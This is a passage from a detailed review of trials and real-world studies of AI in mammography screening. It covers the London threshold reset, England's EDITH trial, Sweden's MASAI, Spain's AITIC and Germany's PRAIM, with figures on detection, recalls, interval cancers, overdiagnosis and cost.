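|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was for the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. The reset achieved this at one service, but at the other the AI still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader. In real use, these flags would have gone to arbitration.

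The AI's ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms had not deteriorated. Kelly and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. This is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. The scores had shifted upwards, so the old threshold was now too low. Newer X-ray machines are one likely cause. In the stored data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women varied from week to week.

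The recall rate was the only useful signal available after two weeks, and it is a poor guide to missed cancers. The whole deployment included only 73 cancers, so a reset that cut the AI's sensitivity by 10 percentage points would have meant about seven more missed cancers over that period, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Kelly and colleagues conclude that services should introduce AI in phases and monitor it continuously.

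There were practical obstacles too. The AI excluded 15% of live cases, compared with 8.7% of stored cases from the same two services. The national screening software could not accept results from an AI, and eight of the nine services that the researchers asked about their procedures still used paper to pass cases from one reader to the next.

### The EDITH trial

Neither study could show what happens when arbitrators use the AI for months on real patients, but England's EDITH trial should. According to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), recruitment opened at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026, later than planned. When the trial was announced in 2025, BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start in April with five AI products. Four companies are now taking part.

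The ISRCTN registration describes three arms of equal size: ordinary double reading, AI as second reader, and AI as triage to one or two readers. In the triage arm, the human readers know the AI's result, and mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration. Each centre runs all three arms and uses one AI product, allocated at random. Women whose mammograms the AI cannot process receive ordinary double reading, but the analysis still counts them in their assigned arm, which gives a realistic picture of what a programme would gain.

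The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that they can opt out and will not know which arm they are in. It also describes a set-up period at each centre, when two people read every mammogram and can consult the AI's result. This lets staff check the system and get used to it before the trial proper, so they will have more experience with it than Warren and colleagues' arbitrators had. A similar period might have caught the London threshold problem.

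The trial's two main outcomes are whether each AI arm finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than the control arm, a figure taken from the Swedish MASAI trial, and whether it recalls no more than two extra women per 1,000. The detection target looks very ambitious for the second-reader arm. Replacing the second reader with AI gained about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 in Stockholm and, after arbitration, in Warren and colleagues' study. With 220,000 women in each arm, a gain of that size would be about 44 cancers out of roughly 2,000, and chance alone could easily produce a difference twice as large. The arm could therefore match two human readers, save about a third of the reading time, and still fail the detection test. Whether a programme should then adopt it would depend on the secondary outcomes, which include workload, cost and arbitration rates.

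The workload results will matter greatly to hospitals, although the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. EDITH will also record how readers' performance varies with the AI product, its threshold, the length of a reading session and the reader's experience. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the participating companies' systems on its stored mammograms to find out which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

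The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Enrolment should run until November 2028. The final analysis requires more than three years of follow-up or a second screening round for every woman, so full results on missed cancers are unlikely before the end of 2031.

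## AI deciding how many radiologists read: the MASAI trial in Sweden

A Swedish trial has already produced the kind of results on missed cancers that England is waiting for. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. It was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to finish, according to Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (2026). The AI in this trial did not count as a reader, unlike the systems in Stockholm and London.

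### How the AI sorts the mammograms

The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), gives the procedure for the AI group:

1. The AI, Transpara, gives each mammogram a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. The German third-reader study used the same product.
2. One radiologist reads each mammogram that scores 1 to 9, and two read each one that scores 10.
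3. The radiologists can see the score. On higher-risk mammograms they also see marks around suspicious calcifications and masses.
4. The radiologists recall the women with the highest 1% of scores by default, unless the finding is an obvious false positive.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The women and the staff who took the images did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did.

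In 2023, Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women. The table's figures for the AI group come from medwireNews (2023), a medical news service that covered the report.

| AI score | Radiologists | Marks shown | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 4.7 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 72.3 | 14 |

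The AI separated the groups very well. By these rates, only about 7% of women had a score of 10, fewer than the 10% the researchers had expected, and they accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. The very low detection rate among scores of 1 to 7 is the main argument for leaving such mammograms unread, as researchers did in the Spanish AITIC trial. But that rate includes only cancers that a single radiologist recognised after learning that the AI had rated the mammogram as low risk, so there may have been more.

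Radiologists often overrode the default recall. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in the top group (39%) and judged the other 301 to be obvious false positives, so the rule worked more like a strong prompt than a default. Of the 189 women recalled, 136 had cancer, which means 72% of the recalls in this group were correct, compared with 28% across the whole AI group. About 1% of the mammograms therefore contained more than half of the cancers found. How good the 301 dismissals were depends on how many of those women later turned out to have cancer.

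### More cancers from fewer readings

The 2023 report was a safety analysis, and it showed that detection had not fallen too far for the trial to continue. The second report, in 2025, covered all the women in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the main figures from both.

| | 2023 safety analysis | 2025 detection analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | about 80,000 | about 106,000 |
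| Cancers found per 1,000, AI group | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, control group | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Fall in number of readings | 44.3% | 44.2% |

The first difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), while the second was clearly significant (p = 0.002). The gain grew because the gap was much larger among the last 26,000 or so women. Subtracting the first report's counts from the second's gives 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group for these women. The radiologists may have become better at using the AI, but the change between the two phases could also be chance.

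Radiologists found cancer in 338 women in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with only seven more false positives in the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening*. By comparison, second readers in the Dutch study produced about six false positives for every extra cancer, and adding the AI as a third reader in Germany produced 14. Chance alone could move the figure of seven by about 80 in either direction, but even 85 more false positives would be only about one per extra cancer, a much lower rate than in any of the designs described so far.

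The workload figure is a count of readings. In the 2023 analysis, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated that at 50 readings an hour the difference would equal 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. The estimate assumes that every reading takes the same time, although a mammogram with several marks to check probably takes longer than one with none.

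MASAI avoided the extra arbitration that used up part of the savings in Stockholm and London. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists sent 4.0% of women in the AI group to consensus discussion, compared with 3.9% in the control group. Because the AI has no vote in MASAI, a radiologist who thinks a mark is wrong can ignore it. This is quicker, but for women with scores of 8 or 9, one radiologist can dismiss a correct mark and nobody else will look at it.

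### Interval cancers: what the primary outcome shows

The trial's main question was whether the AI pathway would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers after two years of follow-up. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18, p = 0.41).

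The registry entry defines success as an interval cancer rate with AI at most 20% higher than without it, and superiority as a significantly lower rate. The upper confidence limit for the ratio of the two rates is 1.18, just inside the 20% margin, so the AI pathway is non-inferior but not shown to be superior. The result is consistent with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, or from about 620 fewer to about 320 more per million women screened.

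Much of the coverage presented the result as a reduction. Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and Allegretto wrote that AI-supported mammography reduces them by 12%. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, wrongly described "significant decreases". A 12% fall is the best single estimate, but if the two pathways had the same interval cancer rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time.

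MASAI was also far too small to establish a 12% fall. At these rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and MASAI had about 53,000. Even EDITH, with 220,000 women in each group and a higher interval cancer rate because of England's three-year gap between screens, would have only about a 60% chance. The non-inferiority result is still valuable because it means that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers, which no randomised trial had shown before.

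Gommers and colleagues also report that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the faster-growing types (43 against 59). The three counts overlap heavily because they include many of the same tumours. Gommers and colleagues present the differences as descriptive, and even the largest would not be statistically significant on its own.

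Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group than in the control group (80.5% vs 73.8%, p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both. The difference in sensitivity is the strongest statistical evidence in the 2026 paper that AI improved screening, but whether it was an improvement depends on what the additional cancers were.

### Early detection or overdiagnosis

The counts below combine figures from the three reports. In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never would. The counts of in situ interval cancers come from subtraction.

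| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening, invasive | 270 | 217 | +53 |
| Found at screening, in situ | 68 | 45 | +23 |
| Interval cancers, invasive | 75 | 89 | −14 |
| Interval cancers, in situ | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 | +65 |

Doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. Chance may explain part of this, but it would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. The other extra cancers are either tumours that would have been found after the two years or overdiagnosed ones.

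Both kinds count fully towards sensitivity. If the AI group had had the same 355 cancers as the control group and the same 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77%. So the drop in interval cancers accounts for a little under half of the improvement, and the additional diagnoses for the rest. Sensitivity for in situ cancers is even less informative. It was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, although the AI group had 51% more of them. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so they rarely appear between screens, and sensitivity is high no matter how many of them the radiologists miss.

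Critics raised concerns about overdiagnosis when the first results came out. Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography screening* (2023), pointed to the rise in in situ cancers and asked for the grades and biological subtypes of the cancers in each group. He said there would be less reason to worry if these were similar. Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti, whose comment appeared alongside the 2023 report, asked whether an AI can learn to recognise which tumours can grow and spread.

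Lång answered in 2025 that many of the additional in situ cancers were of the more severe type and that the extra invasive cancers included relatively more aggressive ones. The numbers partly support her, since only 23 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were in situ. Even if all 23 were overdiagnosed, 53 extra invasive cancers would remain. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, goes further and treats the extra cancers as a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is weak because a slow-growing tumour that would never have harmed the woman would usually have the same features.

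The NHS studies of the Google system give some independent reason to expect early detection. The system flagged about a quarter of the cancers that the services found three years later, although it often marked the wrong place. Acting on such flags would bring some diagnoses forward by one screening round.

The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed or just found earlier. If the AI only brought diagnoses forward, the control group should have more cancers at its next screen and the totals should converge. If radiologists read both groups' later mammograms in the same way and a gap persists for years, that gap is a fair estimate of overdiagnosis. Lång told Allegretto in January 2026 that the team planned to study the next round and the longer-term incidence of advanced cancers. Sánchez notes that neither overdiagnosis nor breast cancer mortality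 was an endpoint in any of the three analyses.

### Three changes at once

In the AI group, most mammograms had one reader instead of the two used in the control group, radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks, and the highest-risk women were recalled by default. The trial tested these changes together, so it cannot show which of them led to more cancers being found.

Triage is the least likely cause of the higher detection in MASAI, because removing a second reader does not by itself find cancers. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of triage, including MASAI, and found almost no change in detection (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), partly because the researchers in each study chose a threshold that would preserve it. In two American studies where radiologists saw AI marks while reading, detection rose by 31%, but the confidence interval ran from a 10% fall to a 91%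 rise. The marks seem the most likely cause, though the evidence is fairly thin.

Sorting may also help by making radiologists look harder at mammograms they know are more likely to show cancer. About one in 14 women with a score of 10 had a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with one in 200 in the control group.

Lång's team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms so that women with the same score can be compared across the two groups, which should separate some of these effects. For scores of 1 to 7, the AI group had one reader and no marks, so the comparison mostly tests the loss of the second reader. For scores of 8 and 9, it tests one reader with marks against two without. For scores of 10, both groups had two readers, so any difference must come from the scores, the marks or the default recall.

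For now, a programme that adopts only part of the package cannot assume it will get MASAI's results. Linköping University Hospital uses the same AI but has two radiologists read mammograms scored 8 to 10, according to Lyth and colleagues. This rule is more cautious than the trial's and should be at least as safe. Single reading for everyone, which Lyth and colleagues say some vendors recommend, would depart further from the trial's rule.

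### One product, one country and experienced readers

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists reasons the results may not apply elsewhere. The trial took place only in Sweden, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Lång's team also did not collect data on race or ethnicity.

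The American radiologist Wendie Berg, interviewed by Hall, partly answers this by saying that other researchers have widely validated the same version of Transpara across populations and machines. That validation shows that the scores are accurate, but not that less experienced radiologists would respond to them as the Swedish ones did. The London services had to reset their AI's threshold within weeks even though its accuracy had held up. Lång is more optimistic, and told Lund University that getting started is "a rather low bar" because it mainly involves adding software to existing IT systems. This may be true in Sweden, but it was not in the English services that still passed cases between readers on paper.

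MASAI used Transpara version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so under MASAI's rule fewer of these cancers would be read by only one radiologist. Results for interval cancers did not improve (44.5% against 45.0%). An upgrade would therefore probably make the triage safer, but there is little sign that it would catch more of the cancers that screening now misses.

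The results are hardest to apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The trial's pathway would add a second reader there for the mammograms the AI scored highest and keep one reader for the rest, so it would save no reading time.

### What it would cost

Lång's team is working on its own cost-effectiveness analysis, but Lyth and colleagues have already built a model from the 2023 detection rates. It follows 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74 and uses Linköping's rule that two readers examine mammograms scored 8 to 10.

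In the model, AI saves €59,320 per 1,000 women and adds 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are), or about four days per woman. Nearly all the benefit comes from treating cancers at an earlier stage. None of the saving comes from reading, because radiologists make 11,810 fewer readings, worth €20,703, but the AI licence costs €20,840. Under MASAI's rule, which uses two readers only for scores of 10, screening itself becomes €5,394 cheaper.

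That benefit depends on an assumption that MASAI's later results contradict. The model assumes that AI does not raise the total number of cancers diagnosed, so each extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer. This roughly halves interval cancers, from 0.15% to 0.08% of women aged 55 to 74 each year. The trial's best estimate was a 12% fall, and its confidence interval excludes a halving. Finding a tumour one screening round earlier would still bring some benefit, but probably much less than in the model. Lyth and colleagues also suggest that even if AI finds no more cancers, the shortage of radiologists might justify the slightly higher cost.

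## AI clearing low-risk mammograms without a human reader: the AITIC trial in Spain

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including the many that the AI had rated as low risk. AITIC (Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Program in Córdoba), a trial in Spain, tested what happens if no radiologist reads the low-risk ones. It used the same product, Transpara version 1.7. The team, led by the radiologist Esperanza Elías-Cabot, published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Radiologists at the trial's hospital had simulated this approach in 2021 on nearly 16,000 stored examinations. AuntMinnie reported then that AI could spare radiologists over 70% of the examinations without a loss of sensitivity.

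### Two ways of reading every examination

The trial covered 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who came for routine two-yearly screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had a standard digital mammogram and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, or three-dimensional mammography, in which a computer turns X-rays taken from several angles into a stack of thin slices. According to the trial's registration, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, which machine a woman went to depended on chance, so the two groups should be similar. Women with breast implants or symptoms could not take part.

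Each examination went through two strategies in parallel:

1. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it independently, without AI.
2. In the AI strategy, an examination that Transpara scored 1 to 7 counted as normal, and no radiologist looked. Two radiologists read each one that scored 8 to 10, with the AI's support.

The hospital followed up the women whom either strategy selected, so nobody in the trial depended on the AI alone. The Córdoba programme also has no arbitration, and it recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*).

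OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main results, and cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) gives the confidence intervals. The number of recalls is calculated from the share of recalled women who had cancer.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy | Change (95% confidence interval) |
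|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +1.0 |
| Women recalled | about 1,500 (4.8%) | about 1,720 (5.5%) | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 13.2 | 13.2 | none |

The researchers set a relative non-inferiority margin of 5% for both detection and recalls. Detection met it easily and was significantly better. Recalls did not meet it, and even the lower end of the confidence interval, a 9% rise, is outside the margin, which is good evidence of a real increase. Allegretto wrongly reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate was non-inferior.

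The 30 extra cancers came with about 190 extra false positives, or roughly six for each cancer. That is about the same ratio as for the second reader in the Dutch study, and much higher than in MASAI, where false positives barely rose. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ ones, which works out to 16 and 14 extra cancers. Nearly half of the gain was therefore in situ, compared with under a third in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is at least as much of a concern here.

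### Why recalls rose when most examinations went unread

The increase in recalls must have come from the examinations that the radiologists read, because leaving the other two thirds unread should have reduced recalls by preventing false alarms. In the AI strategy, the radiologists recalled about 1,720 of the 11,384 women with scores of 8 to 10, or 15%. The standard readers recalled at most 1,490 of the same women, because at least 11 of their recalls had lower scores.

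The AI's marks are the most likely cause of the rise in recalls in AITIC. For a year before the trial, the Córdoba programme read every examination twice with the marks in view. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared 11,998 women from that year with the same number from the year before. Recalls rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, the same 0.7-point increase as in AITIC, although no examination went unread. The evidence is only moderately good because this is a before-and-after comparison and the earlier year was the first of the covid pandemic.

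The radiologists also knew that every examination they read had a high score. They found cancer in about one in 50 of these examinations, compared with one in 158 in the standard strategy, so it would be reasonable for them to recall women more readily.

Because there was no arbitration, each of these suspicions then led to a recall. A consensus discussion like Stockholm's, which kept recalls down despite the AI's additional flags, would probably have prevented many of the false positives, but the London arbitrators' record suggests that it would also have dismissed some of the extra cancers.

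### Standard mammography and tomosynthesis

The overall figures do not show the large difference between the two kinds of image. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Standard mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in readings | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | stable |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 points | stable |
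| Cancers in unread examinations | 2 | 9 |
| Examinations cleared unread | about 10,800 | about 9,100 |
| Cancers per 1,000 cleared | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Nearly all of the extra cancers and recalls came from standard mammography, probably because overlapping tissue can look like a tumour on a flat image. A radiologist who sees an AI mark on a tomosynthesis examination can scroll through the slices to check it, but on a standard mammogram the only way to check may be to recall the woman.

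Tomosynthesis also accounts for nine of the 11 cancers that the AI rated as low risk. If the AI were equally safe on both kinds of image, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in 30. The AI may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, or radiologists may be better at it, since the slices show them subtle cancers that a flat image hides. For standard mammography, the rate of 0.2 cancers per 1,000 reassuringly matches the rate radiologists found among MASAI's low scores.

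A programme that let AI clear only standard mammograms unread would have missed two cancers this way instead of 11, and still saved about 21,500 readings. Before the trial's results came out, Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, judged the evidence insufficient to recommend any use of AI for tomosynthesis. A Norwegian simulation by Moshina and colleagues on 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations is more encouraging. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that AI triage could cut readings by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In AITIC, the equivalent share of missed cancers was 5.6% across both kinds of image.

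### The cancers that only one strategy found

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Sorting these cancers by AI score separates the effect of leaving examinations unread from the effect of reading with AI support.

| AI score | Found by both | Standard strategy only | AI strategy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (unread in the AI strategy) | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 8–10 (two radiologists with AI support) | 174 | 13 | 54 |
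| All | 174 | 24 | 54 |

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with its product to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, because radiologists using the AI also missed 13 cancers that the standard readers recalled. Those 13 probably mostly reflect ordinary variation between readers, as do some of the 54. Two pairs of radiologists reading the same mammograms without AI would also each find some cancers that the other pair missed.

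Even 24 against 54 isn't quite the right comparison for deciding whether to leave mammograms unread. The AI-supported radiologists found 41 more cancers than the standard readers among examinations scored 8 to 10, but the trial missed 11 by leaving the rest unread. If two radiologists had read the low-scored examinations in the usual way and used AI support only for the others, they would have found 239 cancers. Leaving examinations unread therefore missed 11 cancers among 31,301 women, or about 350 per million screened, and saved 39,834 readings.

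Most of the 11 cancers were subtle. According to ScreenPoint Medical, ten of them (91%) were noticed by only one of the two standard readers. A single radiologist reading the low-scored examinations would therefore have found about six, but only if that radiologist read as the standard readers did, without seeing the score. In the programme's earlier year of AI-supported reading, radiologists who could see the AI's findings found just one cancer among 7,917 low-risk examinations. In AITIC, standard readers who could not see the AI's findings found 11 among 19,917, over four times the rate. The numbers are too small to be sure, but they fit the worry that readers look less carefully when they know the AI has rated an image as low risk. If so, a programme that keeps a human reader for these images should hide the score.

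### What the trial cannot tell about interval cancers

Like other paired studies, AITIC cannot compare interval cancers between its two strategies. Doctors diagnosed the 11 women straight away, so nobody will know how many of their tumours would have become apparent before the next screen. Any interval cancers that appear among the participants will be ones that both strategies missed. MASAI's result does not answer the question either, because a human read every mammogram in that trial.

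A rough calculation suggests that the AI strategy could either raise or lower the number of interval cancers. In MASAI, finding 76 more cancers at screening was associated with 11 fewer interval cancers. At that ratio, finding the 41 extra cancers among AITIC's higher-scored examinations would prevent about six. The AI strategy would then cause more interval cancers than it prevented if more than about half of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were diagnosed before the next screen. Counting the participants' interval cancers by AI score would still be useful, because it would show how many cancers both the AI and two radiologists missed in the low-scored examinations.

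### The case for and against clearing a woman unseen

The main argument for leaving low-scored mammograms unread is that radiologists' time could do more good elsewhere. In AITIC's standard strategy, radiologists found 11 cancers among the low-scored examinations. Each took about 3,600 readings to find, compared with about 120 readings per cancer among the higher-scored examinations. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång's team assumed for MASAI, 3,600 readings take about 72 hours. In that time, radiologists could double-read mammograms from 1,800 more women and, at the trial's detection rate, find about 11 cancers.

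This matters where staff shortages limit screening. Silvia Deandrea, who heads the Italian mammography screening group, says in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* that many Italian regions cannot yet extend screening to women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, partly for lack of staff. The gap is wide enough that the argument probably holds, even though the comparison favours AI. Screening more women also takes radiographers, machines and clinics, and younger women have fewer cancers.

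Christiane Kuhl, director of radiology at Aachen University Hospital, goes further. She told AuntMinnieEurope, in an article sponsored by the mammography company Hologic, that AI should replace radiologists in reading screening mammograms, and that radiologists should see only the women with positive findings. She describes reading hundreds of normal mammograms without finding a cancer as "an inhuman task". Algorithms do not get tired or bored, but they can make the same mistake on every similar image, while a tired radiologist's errors vary.

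In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot's team is more careful, calling for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme adopts the method. The image checks matter because a radiologist who opens a blurred or badly positioned mammogram can ask for another, while an AI might give it a low score if the tumour is outside the picture. A programme would also need a reliable way to identify women with symptoms, whom the trial excluded.

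ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's European certificate nor its American clearance covers autonomous use, and that doctors should not base decisions about patients solely on the software's analysis. A hospital that adopted AITIC's rule today would be using the product outside its approved purpose, and would probably bear more of the responsibility for a missed cancer.

Professional bodies have mostly stopped well short of unread mammograms:

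- The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest that programmes should not replace double reading with one radiologist supported by AI. They do suggest AI support for two readers, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty.
- Schiaffino and colleagues treat AI as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule, which is impossible if no radiologist sees the image.
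- New Italian guidelines suggest using AI to choose between one and two readers, as in MASAI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.
- In England's EDITH trial a person reads every image, according to the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in the NHS.

The European guidelines do not directly address leaving mammograms unread by a radiologist. But the panel that writes them is not yet willing to go from two radiologists to one, so it is unlikely to accept having none, and AITIC's failure on recalls won't help persuade it.

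Most women also seem to want a person involved. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* surveyed 1,534 patients at a breast clinic in 2024. About 61% accepted a radiologist and an AI reading their mammogram together, and 67% rejected AI as the only reader. Two thirds would want a radiologist to review the images even if the AI were more accurate, so better accuracy alone may not persuade many of them. The clinic sees women with symptoms, who have more reason to be anxious than women attending routine screening.

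Survey results from the wider public vary by country. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* reports strong support among Swedish women for fully autonomous AI, and lower support in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that British women of screening age liked AI least as a triage tool. They were more positive about AI as an aid or as a replacement for one of the two readers, and neutral about replacing human readers entirely. Being more wary of triage than of full replacement is a little odd, which suggests that many of these opinions are not yet firm.

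Few people answering such surveys will have seen AITIC's figures, or had to weigh a small risk of missing a cancer because no radiologist read the mammogram against a shorter wait for results. The trial's participants signed a consent form, but two radiologists read every examination, so agreeing to take part did not mean accepting a result that no person had checked.

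## AI in routine breast screening: Germany and Denmark

Screening centres in Germany and around Copenhagen started using AI in routine practice before AITIC began enrolling women. Researchers have since reported results for over half a million women from the two countries, more than five times as many as in MASAI. The women were not randomly assigned to AI, so the results depend heavily on the choice of comparison group.

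### The German study, PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, which covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Bunk is chief technology officer of Vara, the German company whose AI the sites used.

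As in the German third-reader study, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference decides on any that either finds suspicious. Vara's software adds two things:

- It tags the least suspicious examinations, a little under 60% of them, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, before anyone opens the images.
- It picks out the most suspicious 1.5% but at first shows nothing. If the radiologist judges one of these examinations normal, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must either change the verdict or reject the alert. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.

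The software gives no opinion on the rest. MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's marks while reading, whereas PRAIM's had to give their own opinion first. Eisemann and colleagues argue that PRAIM's approach limits automation bias. Radiologists don't have to give an opinion before seeing the normal tag, however, and Eisemann and colleagues accept that the tag may work partly through automation bias, by making radiologists less likely to recall a woman the AI has cleared.

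Each of the 119 radiologists could read any examination either in Vara's viewer or in their usual software without AI. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, and the control group consists of the 201,079 for whom neither did. For 59% of the AI group, only one radiologist used the viewer, and the other did not see the AI's result.

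### How the adjustment changed the results

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 14.5 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 14.9 | +20.5% (6.2% to 32.9%) |

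The paper's abstract reports the adjusted figures. In the raw counts, the AI group had 16% more recalls, and a smaller share of the women recalled in that group had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis because radiologists could see the AI's normal tag before choosing a viewer, and that choice affected which study group an examination fell into. Many read the normal-tagged examinations quickly in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Vara's viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom, and annotations made in different viewers did not display well together at the consensus conference. As a result, the AI had tagged 59.4% of the AI group as normal but only 53.3% of the control group, which made AI look worse at finding cancer. The researchers learned of this from feedback sessions during data collection. They tested several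 methods on simulated data and kept the only one that was unbiased and had enough statistical power.

This method is called overlap weighting. For each examination, the researchers estimated the probability that it would end up in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether it had the normal tag. Suppose one pair of radiologists used AI for 90% of its normal-tagged examinations. Each one read with AI gets a weight of 0.1 and each one read without AI gets 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight. Examinations read by a pair that always or never used AI get a weight of zero.

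If the published counts are adjusted only for the tag, by comparing the groups separately among normal-tagged and other examinations, the AI group found about 23% more cancers and recalled about 28% more women. The finding that AI did not raise recalls therefore depends entirely on the adjustment for who read the images. That adjustment implies that the radiologists who used AI most would have recalled many women anyway. This is plausible, and adjusting for individual radiologists instead of teams gave nearly the same result, but there is little evidence for it that doesn't depend on the statistical model.

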